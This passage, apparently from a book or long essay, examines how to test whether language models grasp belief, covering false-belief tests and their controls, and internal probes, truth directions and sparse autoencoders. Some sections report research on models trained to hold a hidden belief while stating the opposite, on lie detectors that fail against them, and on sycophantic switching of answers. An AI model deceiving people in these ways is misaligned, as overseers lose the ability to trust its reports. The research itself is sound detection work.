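A similar problem arose with a 2007 experiment in which babies watched a wooden shape trying to climb a hill. One puppet pushed it up, another pushed it down, and the babies mostly reached for the helper. The experimenters had run several controls, and concluded that babies prefer characters who help. But in 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top. When they made it bounce at the bottom too, babies chose each puppet about half the time. The argument continued until 2024, when a replication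 in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. So running several controls isn't enough if none of them tests the explanation that turns out to matter.

Mitchell's own group found both kinds of error when it tested models on puzzles in which examples show how one coloured grid changes into another. When o3 and two other reasoning models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In one case, o3's rule didn't fit the examples but happened to give the right grid. When the models were given the puzzles as pictures, they sometimes stated the right rule but got the grid wrong because they had misjudged its size. Counting correct grids would give models too much credit when they used an unintended rule and too little when they found the right rule but misjudged the grid's size.

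### Failures that come from the test

A task demand is a difficulty that has nothing to do with the ability a test is meant to measure. Hu and Frank distinguish this from difficulty in general. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but the added difficulty is still arithmetic. Turning the sums into word problems adds a task demand, because a child who can add may have trouble reading.

Hu and Frank tested four abilities, each with a more demanding and a less demanding method. For grammar and for predicting the last word of a passage, they compared asking the model a question with reading its probabilities directly. For two kinds of reasoning, they compared having the model write an answer with having it choose from a list. In one reasoning problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, although $3 is the tempting answer.

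The experiments used 13 base models with between 1 and 70 billion weights. Models generally did better on the less demanding version of a test, and this advantage tended to be smaller for larger models. The Pythia family of models mostly didn't follow this trend, and the trend was not statistically significant for problems like the one about the coat. One model was also tested at ten points during its training, and its abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding versions. A small model's failure on a demanding test is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks the ability than a large model's failure on the same test.

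Guessing explains part of the gap between writing the right answer and choosing it. A model that can't solve a problem will sometimes choose the right answer from a list, but will hardly ever write it. On problems like the one about the coat, small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they preferred odd answers to both. Comparing only the right and tempting answers makes it look as if such a model solved the problem, when it probably didn't. So making a test less demanding may replace a false failure with a false pass. The grammar test avoids this problem because both versions offer two options, but the effect of model size on that test was only just significant.

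A model can also fail a test for the wrong reason when it gets less preparation than the people it is compared with. Millière and Rathkopf discuss an experiment in which people beat models at verb agreement in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

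A model may also fail a test because it needs more computation than the test allows. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because something was "too big". After a few repetitions it preferred "jars", and after more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". The required format can hide an ability too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a base model that can't answer a question about a character's belief in the right format may still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

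### Sam and the bag of popcorn

The longest argument over false passes is about questions that ask what a character believes. In the best-known story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child taking the test has to say where Sally will look for it. In another version, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, so she should think it contains chocolate. Children usually start to pass such false-belief tests at about age four.

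These tests measure whether a model has the concept of belief. A model that answers "chocolate" attributes a belief to Sam, but that doesn't show that the model has any beliefs itself. Failing wouldn't show that it has none, either. A two-year-old who goes to the cupboard for a biscuit presumably believes there are biscuits in it, long before she can say what Sally thinks.

The psychologist Michal Kosinski used 40 new tasks of this kind, so that models could not have memorised them. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the tasks. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports that GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski suggested that either models had acquired the ability to reason about other minds, or the tests had never measured it. In another study, described in *Understanding Large Language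 Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), GPT-4 did as well as people on false-belief tests, but those tests came from published work that was probably in its training data.

New wording prevents a model from repeating a memorised answer, but the plot is still familiar. The model could have learned that when a label is wrong in these stories, somebody believes it. Ullman (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* by changing the story so that the label should no longer fool Sam.

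| Change to the story | What Sam should think | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | It contains popcorn | 95% |
| Sam can't read | The label tells her nothing | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it contains popcorn | It contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | It contains popcorn | 87% |

In a reply quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Kosinski objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks. This was fair, but other researchers then made such changes much more widely. When the container was transparent, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time. Guessing between two answers would have given 50%, so something was biasing the models towards the answer on the label.

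### What the transparent container leaves out

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step where the models went wrong. In one story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating. The researchers added one piece of information at a time.

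| What the story adds | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna looks at the container after reading the label | 37% | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks at it and recognises what it says | Not tested | 27% |

The last two rows differ by only a few words, so the extra length can't explain GPT-4's 90%. Keller and Eisenmann attribute many of the errors to models' limited grasp of the physical world, since a model trained on text has never seen a transparent bag. But stating that anyone could see inside made no difference. GPT-4 seems not to have inferred from Anna's looking at the ice cream that she knew what it was.

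Pi and colleagues accept that this step is arguably a crucial part of understanding other minds. If so, the added sentence supplied part of the reasoning being tested, and the original failure still counts against the model. But the improvement shows that GPT-4 was not just following the rule that people believe labels, because it mostly stopped relying on the label once it was given the missing step.

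The written story may itself mislead. A child watching puppets can decide what matters, but a reader assumes that a writer mentions things for a reason. Hu and colleagues give a version in which Sam can't smell or taste the contents of the transparent bag. A reader might infer from this detail that Sam has to rely on the label. People also do worse on altered stories than on the originals, though still much better than the models they were compared with.

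### Always expecting a mistake

A model can also pass by relying on where objects are usually kept. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might say that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually found there. Swapping the two rooms would reveal this.

*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) mentions a more general shortcut, which is to answer as if the character is always mistaken. Test designers can guard against this by including stories in which the character sees the object move and so has a true belief. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends such stories for another reason, to check that a model can follow the plot at all.

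De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reproduce results from a reworded set of stories like the one about Sally, which show how much this control matters. The last column is the sum of the two percentages minus 100. With only two places to choose from, a model that ignores what the character saw will score about 0, however strongly it favours one kind of answer, and a perfect model will score 100.

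| Model | False belief | True belief | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 19 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 28 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 28 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 35.5 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 46 |

Extra reasoning made o3-mini more likely to expect a character to be mistaken, but no better at telling who was mistaken. Someone who tested it only on false-belief stories would wrongly conclude that the extra reasoning had made it almost perfect. With o1, more reasoning did bring a real improvement.

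A model may also pass by using an ability that isn't specifically about minds. If someone photographs a food truck and the truck then moves, the photograph is out of date, much like a false belief about where the truck is. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, present evidence that two open models treat outdated photographs and false beliefs alike. This isn't obviously a wrong reason to pass, because someone who thinks of beliefs as one kind of representation that can go out of date understands something about belief, though she may still not know how beliefs combine with desires.

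### What larger samples and newer models show

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models with publicly available weights an undemanding test that used true and false beliefs in equal numbers. Each of the 192 passages ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "John looks for the book in the", and they compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two possible places. The largest model had about 32 billion parameters.

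In 14 of the models, the probabilities clearly depended on whether the character had seen the object move, always in the right direction. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people. A model ten times as large was typically about 8 percentage points more accurate. Both people and models chose the old location more often when the sentence said where John "thinks" the book is than when it said where he "looks for" it. So people respond to surface cues too, but nobody takes this to show that they lack the concept of belief.

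This sample did not include the leading commercial models, and the models in it had no chance to reason before answering. De Haan and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini with reasoning, and all four were almost perfect on stories like the one about Sally. The researchers also wrote 14 new stories based on Ullman's alterations, in case his own were in the training data. Claude got full marks on ten of them with reasoning, but on only four without it.

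In one of the new stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With reasoning off, Claude answered that he would believe the label. When asked "Why?", it changed its answer and explained that he had put the toys there. The first answer looks like a failure of performance, although the follow-up question may have hinted that something was wrong.

No model solved the other four stories. GPT-5 got half marks on the two that involved transparent containers, and the other models got none. In one of the remaining two, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. In its reasoning, Claude classified this as a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. But the flower is meant to be in plain view, so Adu would see it when he came back. De Haan and colleagues suggest that a reader has to picture the scene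 to notice this. They report no human scores for these stories, and I suspect some people would say "the chest" too.

Models released since then may well solve all 14, but the stories are now public. Hu and colleagues warn that developers can "train away" a failure by adding the missed questions to the training data. They compare this to adding an entry to a multiplication table whenever someone finds an error, which reduces the errors but doesn't produce a system that can multiply.

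### The same standard for people and models

Researchers often warn that a model may score well on a test without being competent. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers rarely add that a competent model may score badly, though they readily say this about people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls a related habit "anthropofabulation", which means judging animals or machines by an inflated idea of what humans can do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is fair to ignore people's slips when judging their competence but to count those of models.

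It isn't fair to require a perfect score from a model without a reason. The people in Trott and colleagues' study got about one answer in six wrong, so a similar error rate in a model would not show that it lacks the concept of belief. But a pass on a familiar story is weaker evidence of the concept in a model than in a child, because the model is more likely to have encountered hundreds of stories about Sally. This is a reason to test the model on unfamiliar stories, but not to require a perfect score.

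On the collection of tests in *ToMBench* (2024), GPT-4 did better than people on false beliefs but worse overall. *ToMBench* therefore warns against concluding that GPT-4 understood minds as well as people do. That standard is reasonable if researchers also apply it in reverse: they shouldn't treat a failure on false beliefs alone as decisive when a model passes nearly everything else.

Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a model's success because the model reached it in a way people don't. They would call a model competent at addition if it used an unfamiliar method that works for any sum, but not if it looked up each answer in an enormous table. This seems right for addition. For reasoning about minds, Hu and colleagues instead want tests to show whether models use the same computations as people. That is a good question for psychologists, but a model could use different computations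 and still have the concept of belief, unless having the concept requires one particular way of thinking.

### When excuses go too far

A defender of models can blame any failure on something the task requires besides the ability being tested. A dispute about analogies shows how to limit this defence. GPT-3 did about as well as people on problems such as "If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" When Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell reordered the alphabet, GPT models did much worse, while people did about as well as before. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly.

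Blaming a failure on counting is a good excuse because it can be tested. If counting is the problem, the model should succeed when it can use a program to count, or when the prompt numbers the letters. If it still fails, the excuse was wrong. A defender who then blames the layout, and after that the length of the prompt, is no longer accepting any result as evidence against the model. A sceptic makes the same mistake by attributing every success to similar examples in the training data without saying what new test would be convincing.

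Anyone who excuses a model's failure should identify a particular difficulty, and removing that difficulty should raise scores on new questions. The change must not give the answer away, and handling the difficulty must not be part of the ability being tested. Telling GPT-4 that Anna recognises the ice cream comes close to breaking both of these conditions. Excuses matter less when someone is deciding whether to use a model. If a model is going to advise distressed people, it needs to understand them under ordinary conditions, whatever caused its mistakes in the laboratory.

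### How to read a pass or a failure

1. Before the test, write down which ability it is meant to measure and which scores would count for and against it.
2. After a pass or a failure, pick the rival explanations that could apply and run the control for each, using new questions.
3. If the result changes, as when a pass disappears once the bag is transparent, give the rival explanation the credit. If it survives, become more confident about the ability, or about its absence.
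4. Give people the same questions, with the same instructions and examples.

| Result | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The model memorised the answer | Use unpublished questions and a fixed copy of the model |
| Pass | It recognised the plot | Change a detail that reverses the right answer |
| Pass | It assumes that characters are mistaken | Include as many true beliefs as false ones |
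| Pass | It relies on what usually goes where | Swap the objects or places |
| Pass | It guessed | Ask more questions and compare the score with chance |
| Failure | It lost track of the story | Ask where the object really is |
| Failure | It misunderstood the question or the format | Compare the probabilities of the possible answers |
| Failure | It had to answer too quickly | Let it reason first |
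| Failure | It lacked a background fact | State the fact, and in another copy add an equally long sentence that doesn't help |
| Failure | The question is unclear | Check whether people give the intended answer |

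## Whether evidence from inside the model can settle the matter

Researchers can get more answers from a model by rewording a story or swapping two rooms, but they still have to decide what the answers mean. If they have the model's weights, they can also record and alter the network's internal activity as it processes a sentence, which psychologists cannot do with a two-year-old. If models have beliefs, researchers might find them there instead of guessing at them from what the models say.

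### Reading an activation and changing it

A network processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer turns into a new list. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. Later tokens receive information from earlier ones, so the list for the last token can reflect the whole sentence.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these numbers. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes how to train one to detect truth. The researcher collects sentences she can label with confidence, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). She runs each sentence through the model and saves the last token's activations from one layer. She then trains the probe to predict the labels from the activations alone and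 tests it on new sentences.

Many probes use a simple formula:

probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights the probe has learned, and w·h is the sum of their products. Researchers call w a truth direction. Suppose a model had only two activations per token and w was (2, −1). If "Paris is in France" produced the activations (1.5, 0.5), w·h would be 2.5 and the probability 0.92. If "Paris is in Japan" produced (−0.5, 1), w·h would be −2 and the probability 0.12.

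A probe might compute the answer itself instead of finding information that the model has already computed. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained probes to detect concepts such as ambition and envy in short passages, and describe ways to check for this. A researcher can shuffle the training labels or scramble the model's input text, either of which should ruin the probe's accuracy. Another check is to make the probe much smaller. The probes in the paper still worked well with fewer than 80 weights, which suggests that the information was in the activations.

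The model may still not use that information. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices by reversing the tips of his uncle, who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and come entirely from the uncle, but the uncle believes the opposite and buys shares based on his own tips.

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe detects by changing the activations and observing the output. In the invented example, subtracting w from the activations for "Paris is in France" gives (−0.5, 1.5), and the probe's probability falls from 0.92 to 0.08. That fall follows from the probe's formula, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the information. It would be evidence of use if the model started to answer that Paris is not in France.

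*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) shows why the second step matters. It compares two models that make recommendations, both of which contain readable information about how likely various things are. Changing that information altered one model's recommendations in the expected way fairly reliably, with a score of 0.77 where 0.5 is chance. The other model scored 0.52, so it probably made its recommendations some other way. Changing the activations at a single layer and position had no effect on behaviour. Changes had an effect only when they covered many layers and positions. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a piece of information, since the researcher may have changed only one copy of it.

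### Four conditions for a belief-like state

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives four conditions for counting a model's internal state as belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should know | Compare the probe's readings with settled facts, such as which country a city is in |
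| Coherence | Readings fit together | Compare "The cup is to the right of the dog" with "The dog is to the left of the cup", and a sentence with its negation |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works for different subjects | Train the probe on cities and test it on numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the state to produce its output | Make the model represent "Umbrellas keep people dry" as false, and see whether it still recommends an umbrella in the rain |

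Herrmann and Levinstein point out that their accuracy criterion is close to Davidson's principle of charity, since both start by assuming that the subject is right about obvious things. They adopt the criterion because true beliefs should help explain why models succeed at so many tasks.

Uniformity is the least convincing as a condition on belief itself. A model could track truth in one way for geography and another for arithmetic, and it would be odd to deny it beliefs for that reason. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model might have beliefs in some sense. They include uniformity mainly because it makes an internal state useful to researchers, who want to read a model's opinion on questions they can't answer themselves.

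Whether the model uses the state matters most to a representationalist, because it concerns the state's causal role, but it is also the hardest thing to test. True beliefs help an honest speaker inform people and a liar deceive them, so the effect of changing a belief depends on what the model is trying to do.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Early results were encouraging. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about several subjects, such as animals and companies, and tested them on a subject left out of the training. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with a larger model, the probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts.

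Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. They trained new probes on the original scientific facts and negated statements about companies, but these probes were right only 53% to 60% of the time. The probes had evidently found something that correlated with truth in plain statements but not in negated ones.

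Collin Burns and colleagues had trained probes without labels, using pairs consisting of a sentence and its negation. They required only that the two probabilities a probe gave to each pair add up to about 1 and be far apart. But a probe can meet both requirements by giving 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one. The probes Levinstein and Herrmann trained this way mostly did that, and were right 50% to 57% of the time.

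Later probes did much better. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported truth directions that carried over from one subject to another, including to negated statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with a classifier given only the words of each sentence, not the activations. After training on plain and negated statements about cities, the probes were right 96% and 99% of the time about negated statements on Spanish translation. The word-only classifier was right 50% of the time, so wording can't explain the probes' success.

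Wording may explain one of their failures, however. When the probe was trained on statements that one number was larger than another and tested on statements that one was smaller, it was right 7% of the time on a 13-billion-weight model, close to the 0% that a classifier relying on wording would score. On a 70-billion-weight model it was right 55% of the time, which is still close to guessing.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that how well a probe classifies negated statements depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative statements got almost all negated ones backwards, labelling true ones false and false ones true. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe classified both kinds well. Two researchers could therefore study the same model at different layers and reach opposite conclusions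 about whether it represents truth.

Poulis and colleagues scored probes by how often they rate a true statement above a false one, so 0.5 is chance. Even in the good layers, a probe trained on statements about how many cities in a list of two are in a certain country scored only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations did contain information about which of these statements were true, but in a different form. The largest model they tested had about 9 billion weights, and bigger models may represent truth more uniformly.

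### What else a truth probe may detect

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that models have some truth directions that work for almost everything and others that work for a single subject. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, generally worked on the others. But they scored only about 0.55 at detecting when Llama-3.3-70B had switched its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all the kinds, including the switched answers, did well on all of them.

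Ying and colleagues then pushed a smaller Llama model's activations along these directions while it answered factual questions. Most of the narrow directions strengthened its preference for the right answer and the general direction weakened it, though the effects were small. So the direction that best met the uniformity condition did badly on the use condition. The questions were all factual, which favoured the narrow directions, but the result is still a problem for anyone who hopes to find one state that meets all four conditions.

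Probes can also fail when a model plays a character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They tested eight existing probes on the models' answers, and many failed, especially when the true and false answers both followed the prompt that set up the character.

To find out why, they built tests that separated truth from something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model is told to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The test compares "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. A probe that scores "[11]" higher has probably learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions. The other two tests separated truth from what the model was likely to say and from what its character believed. Each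 of the eight probes failed at least one test. A new probe, trained on elementary facts that included answers that went against instructions, passed all three, so the failures don't show that the models lack a representation of truth.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and say the opposite. The detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. The best detector, another model that read the reasoning text, scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, though Cooney had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. Reasoning text is output, so on this test behavioural evidence did better than evidence from inside the model.

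Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to some assumptions behind earlier probes and use one with more than two categories. This is a sensible change, because a probe with only the categories "true" and "false" will label a statement as one or the other even where the model has no belief about it, for example a statement about the birth year of a poet who never existed.

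### The Golden Gate Bridge

Researchers have also looked for concepts inside models. A model seems to store far more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's activations from a few "features" chosen from a very long list. They then look at which texts activate each feature most strongly.

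Beckmann and Queloz review this work in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). Their main example is a feature that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It was active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. It reached its highest levels only for this bridge, which suggests that it was not a feature for bridges or landmarks in general.

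The researchers then forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum. When asked what its physical form was, the model had previously answered that it had none, but now it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its towers and cables.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model has something that works like a concept, because a single state links many descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge and affects the model's output. This is good evidence on the representation account of concepts but weaker evidence on the ability account, since a model that describes itself as a bridge shows little skill at telling bridges from other things. Forcing a feature to ten times its maximum is also a crude way to find out what it does. A more useful test would be to switch the feature off and check whether the model could no longer answer questions about the Golden Gate Bridge but could still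 answer questions about the Brooklyn Bridge.

The method is also open to doubt. Beckmann and Queloz mention that sparse autoencoders sometimes split one feature into several, or find patterns that don't hold up on new text. Any system that predicts text well will also have some inner states that correlate with bridges, which is why Beckmann and Queloz put so much weight on the intervention.

### Why internal methods need behaviour

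Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that we can't tell what a state is by looking inside a system unless we also observe what the system does in many different circumstances.

One of their reasons is that a probe learns whatever separates the sentences marked "true" from those marked "false". If every true sentence in the training set is also widely believed, the probe may have learned to detect what is widely believed. Researchers can deal with this by including popular mistakes, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Separating "true" from "accepted by experts" is much harder, because researchers would need truths that experts reject or don't know, and nobody is in a position to label them.

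Their other main reason is that a probe can't distinguish belief from acceptance. A model might plan a route as if a bridge were closed, as the dispatcher did, without believing that it was. The state that represented the bridge as closed could still guide the model's plans, fit with its other states and take the same form as they do, so it could meet the four conditions well without being a belief. To find out whether the state was belief or acceptance, a researcher would have to vary the evidence and the practical stakes, since belief should follow the evidence and acceptance should change with the stakes.

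They borrow an example from neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields to find their way in the dark. Scientists had studied the fish's responses by applying electrical signals to the whole body. They realised only when they watched the fish hunt that such signals came mainly from other fish, and that prey produced much more local ones. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

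For models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training and standing instructions, the prompt, the available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see. They don't want researchers to give up internal methods. Their argument about how to identify a state is persuasive, and von Klinski and colleagues' work supports it. Von Klinski and colleagues had to define a model's "default belief" before they could ask whether a probe had found it, and they defined it as what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. But researchers can also take probe readings while making the changes that Friedman and Duede recommend. Many readings taken as the stakes and the evidence change may distinguish belief from acceptance, even if a single reading can't.

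### Why behaviour needs internal methods

The opposing argument is that two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. Levinstein and Herrmann adapt Quine's example of several bushes clipped into identical elephants, with their branches arranged quite differently inside. Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a list, is the extreme case.

Beckmann and Queloz describe a real case. Some small networks first memorise their training examples and then, after a long period without apparent progress, suddenly become able to handle new ones. The networks become simpler inside during this change, but their answers to the training examples stay the same. New examples do reveal the difference, so this case supports better behavioural tests as much as it supports looking inside.

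Herrmann and Levinstein add that we can learn less from a model's behaviour than from a person's. Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model can't spend the money and may not care about it. In 2024 they wrote that models do no long-term planning and can do little except produce text. This is no longer true of agents, and Smolin and Wilder's success in predicting models' decisions suggests that we can now learn a good deal from behaviour.

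*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) provides the best evidence on this side. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin, then used a truth probe on false statements the figure would have believed, such as that an invisible "aether" carries light. On a scale where 0 is a typical false statement and 1 a typical true one, training on 300 answers in character moved these statements up by only 0.05, and a more thorough kind of character training moved them up by 0.12. For comparison, training on harmful examples, which makes a model misbehave much more widely, moved false statements about historical atrocities up by 0.28.

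The last two models behaved similarly. When someone challenged a false claim, the model with thorough character training defended it 62% of the time and the misbehaving model 56%. An observer who saw only these figures would think the two kinds of training had gone about equally deep. The comparison is rough, because the two models were defending different claims, and Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probe may detect something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text, rather than truth itself. But the comparison still gives researchers a reason to look for further differences in behaviour that they might not have thought to test.

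### When a probe and behaviour disagree

Suppose a haulage firm trains a planning agent on its records, which state that a bridge is closed. The agent tells every user that the bridge is closed, and it sends lorries on a long detour. But a truth probe that has worked well on negation and role-play gives "The bridge is closed" a probability of only 0.1.

The disagreement would need little explanation if the probe or the agent were unsure. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared probes with the answers of two early models and found that when the two disagreed, at least one was usually unsure. Confident disagreements were rare on two of their three sets of questions. To rule this out, suppose that the agent says "closed" 98 times out of 100, and that the probe is usually right when it gives a probability this low.

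An interpretationist would say that the agent believes the bridge is closed, because this best explains what it says and where it sends the lorries. The probe's result can't refute that interpretation, but the researcher can use it to decide where to look for behaviour that doesn't fit. For example, the researcher might ask the agent to estimate how much the bridge will earn in tolls this month. An estimate of zero would fit the interpretation, but if the agent predicts the usual income, its behaviour is mixed and the interpretationist has to reconsider whether it believes the bridge is closed.

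A narrow dispositionalist would reach much the same conclusion, treating the probe as a possible sign of dispositions that nobody has tested yet. A wide dispositionalist would still consider the agent a borderline believer at best, because neither the detour nor the probe shows whether it is conscious.

A representationalist can't say whether the agent believes the bridge is closed until someone intervenes on its internal states. Suppose the researcher changes the activations across many layers so that the probe's reading for "The bridge is closed" rises from 0.1 to 0.9. If nothing the agent says or does changes, the probe was probably reading something left over from earlier training that the agent no longer uses. The researcher should then look for another state that, when she changes it, makes the agent send lorries over the bridge. If she finds one, that state is the better candidate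 for the agent's belief, and the agent believes the bridge is closed.

But suppose the agent had been predicting the usual toll income, and the change makes it predict none. Then the state that the probe found leads the agent to estimate income as if the bridge were open, while another state leads it to plan routes as if the bridge were closed. The agent may have contradictory beliefs, or it may believe that the bridge is open and only accept that it is closed when it plans deliveries. To find out, the researcher could undo the change and ask the agent to route an ambulance when a long detour could kill the patient. If the agent sends the ambulance over the bridge, the representationalist has good reason to say that it believed the bridge was open, and the interpretationist would now agree.
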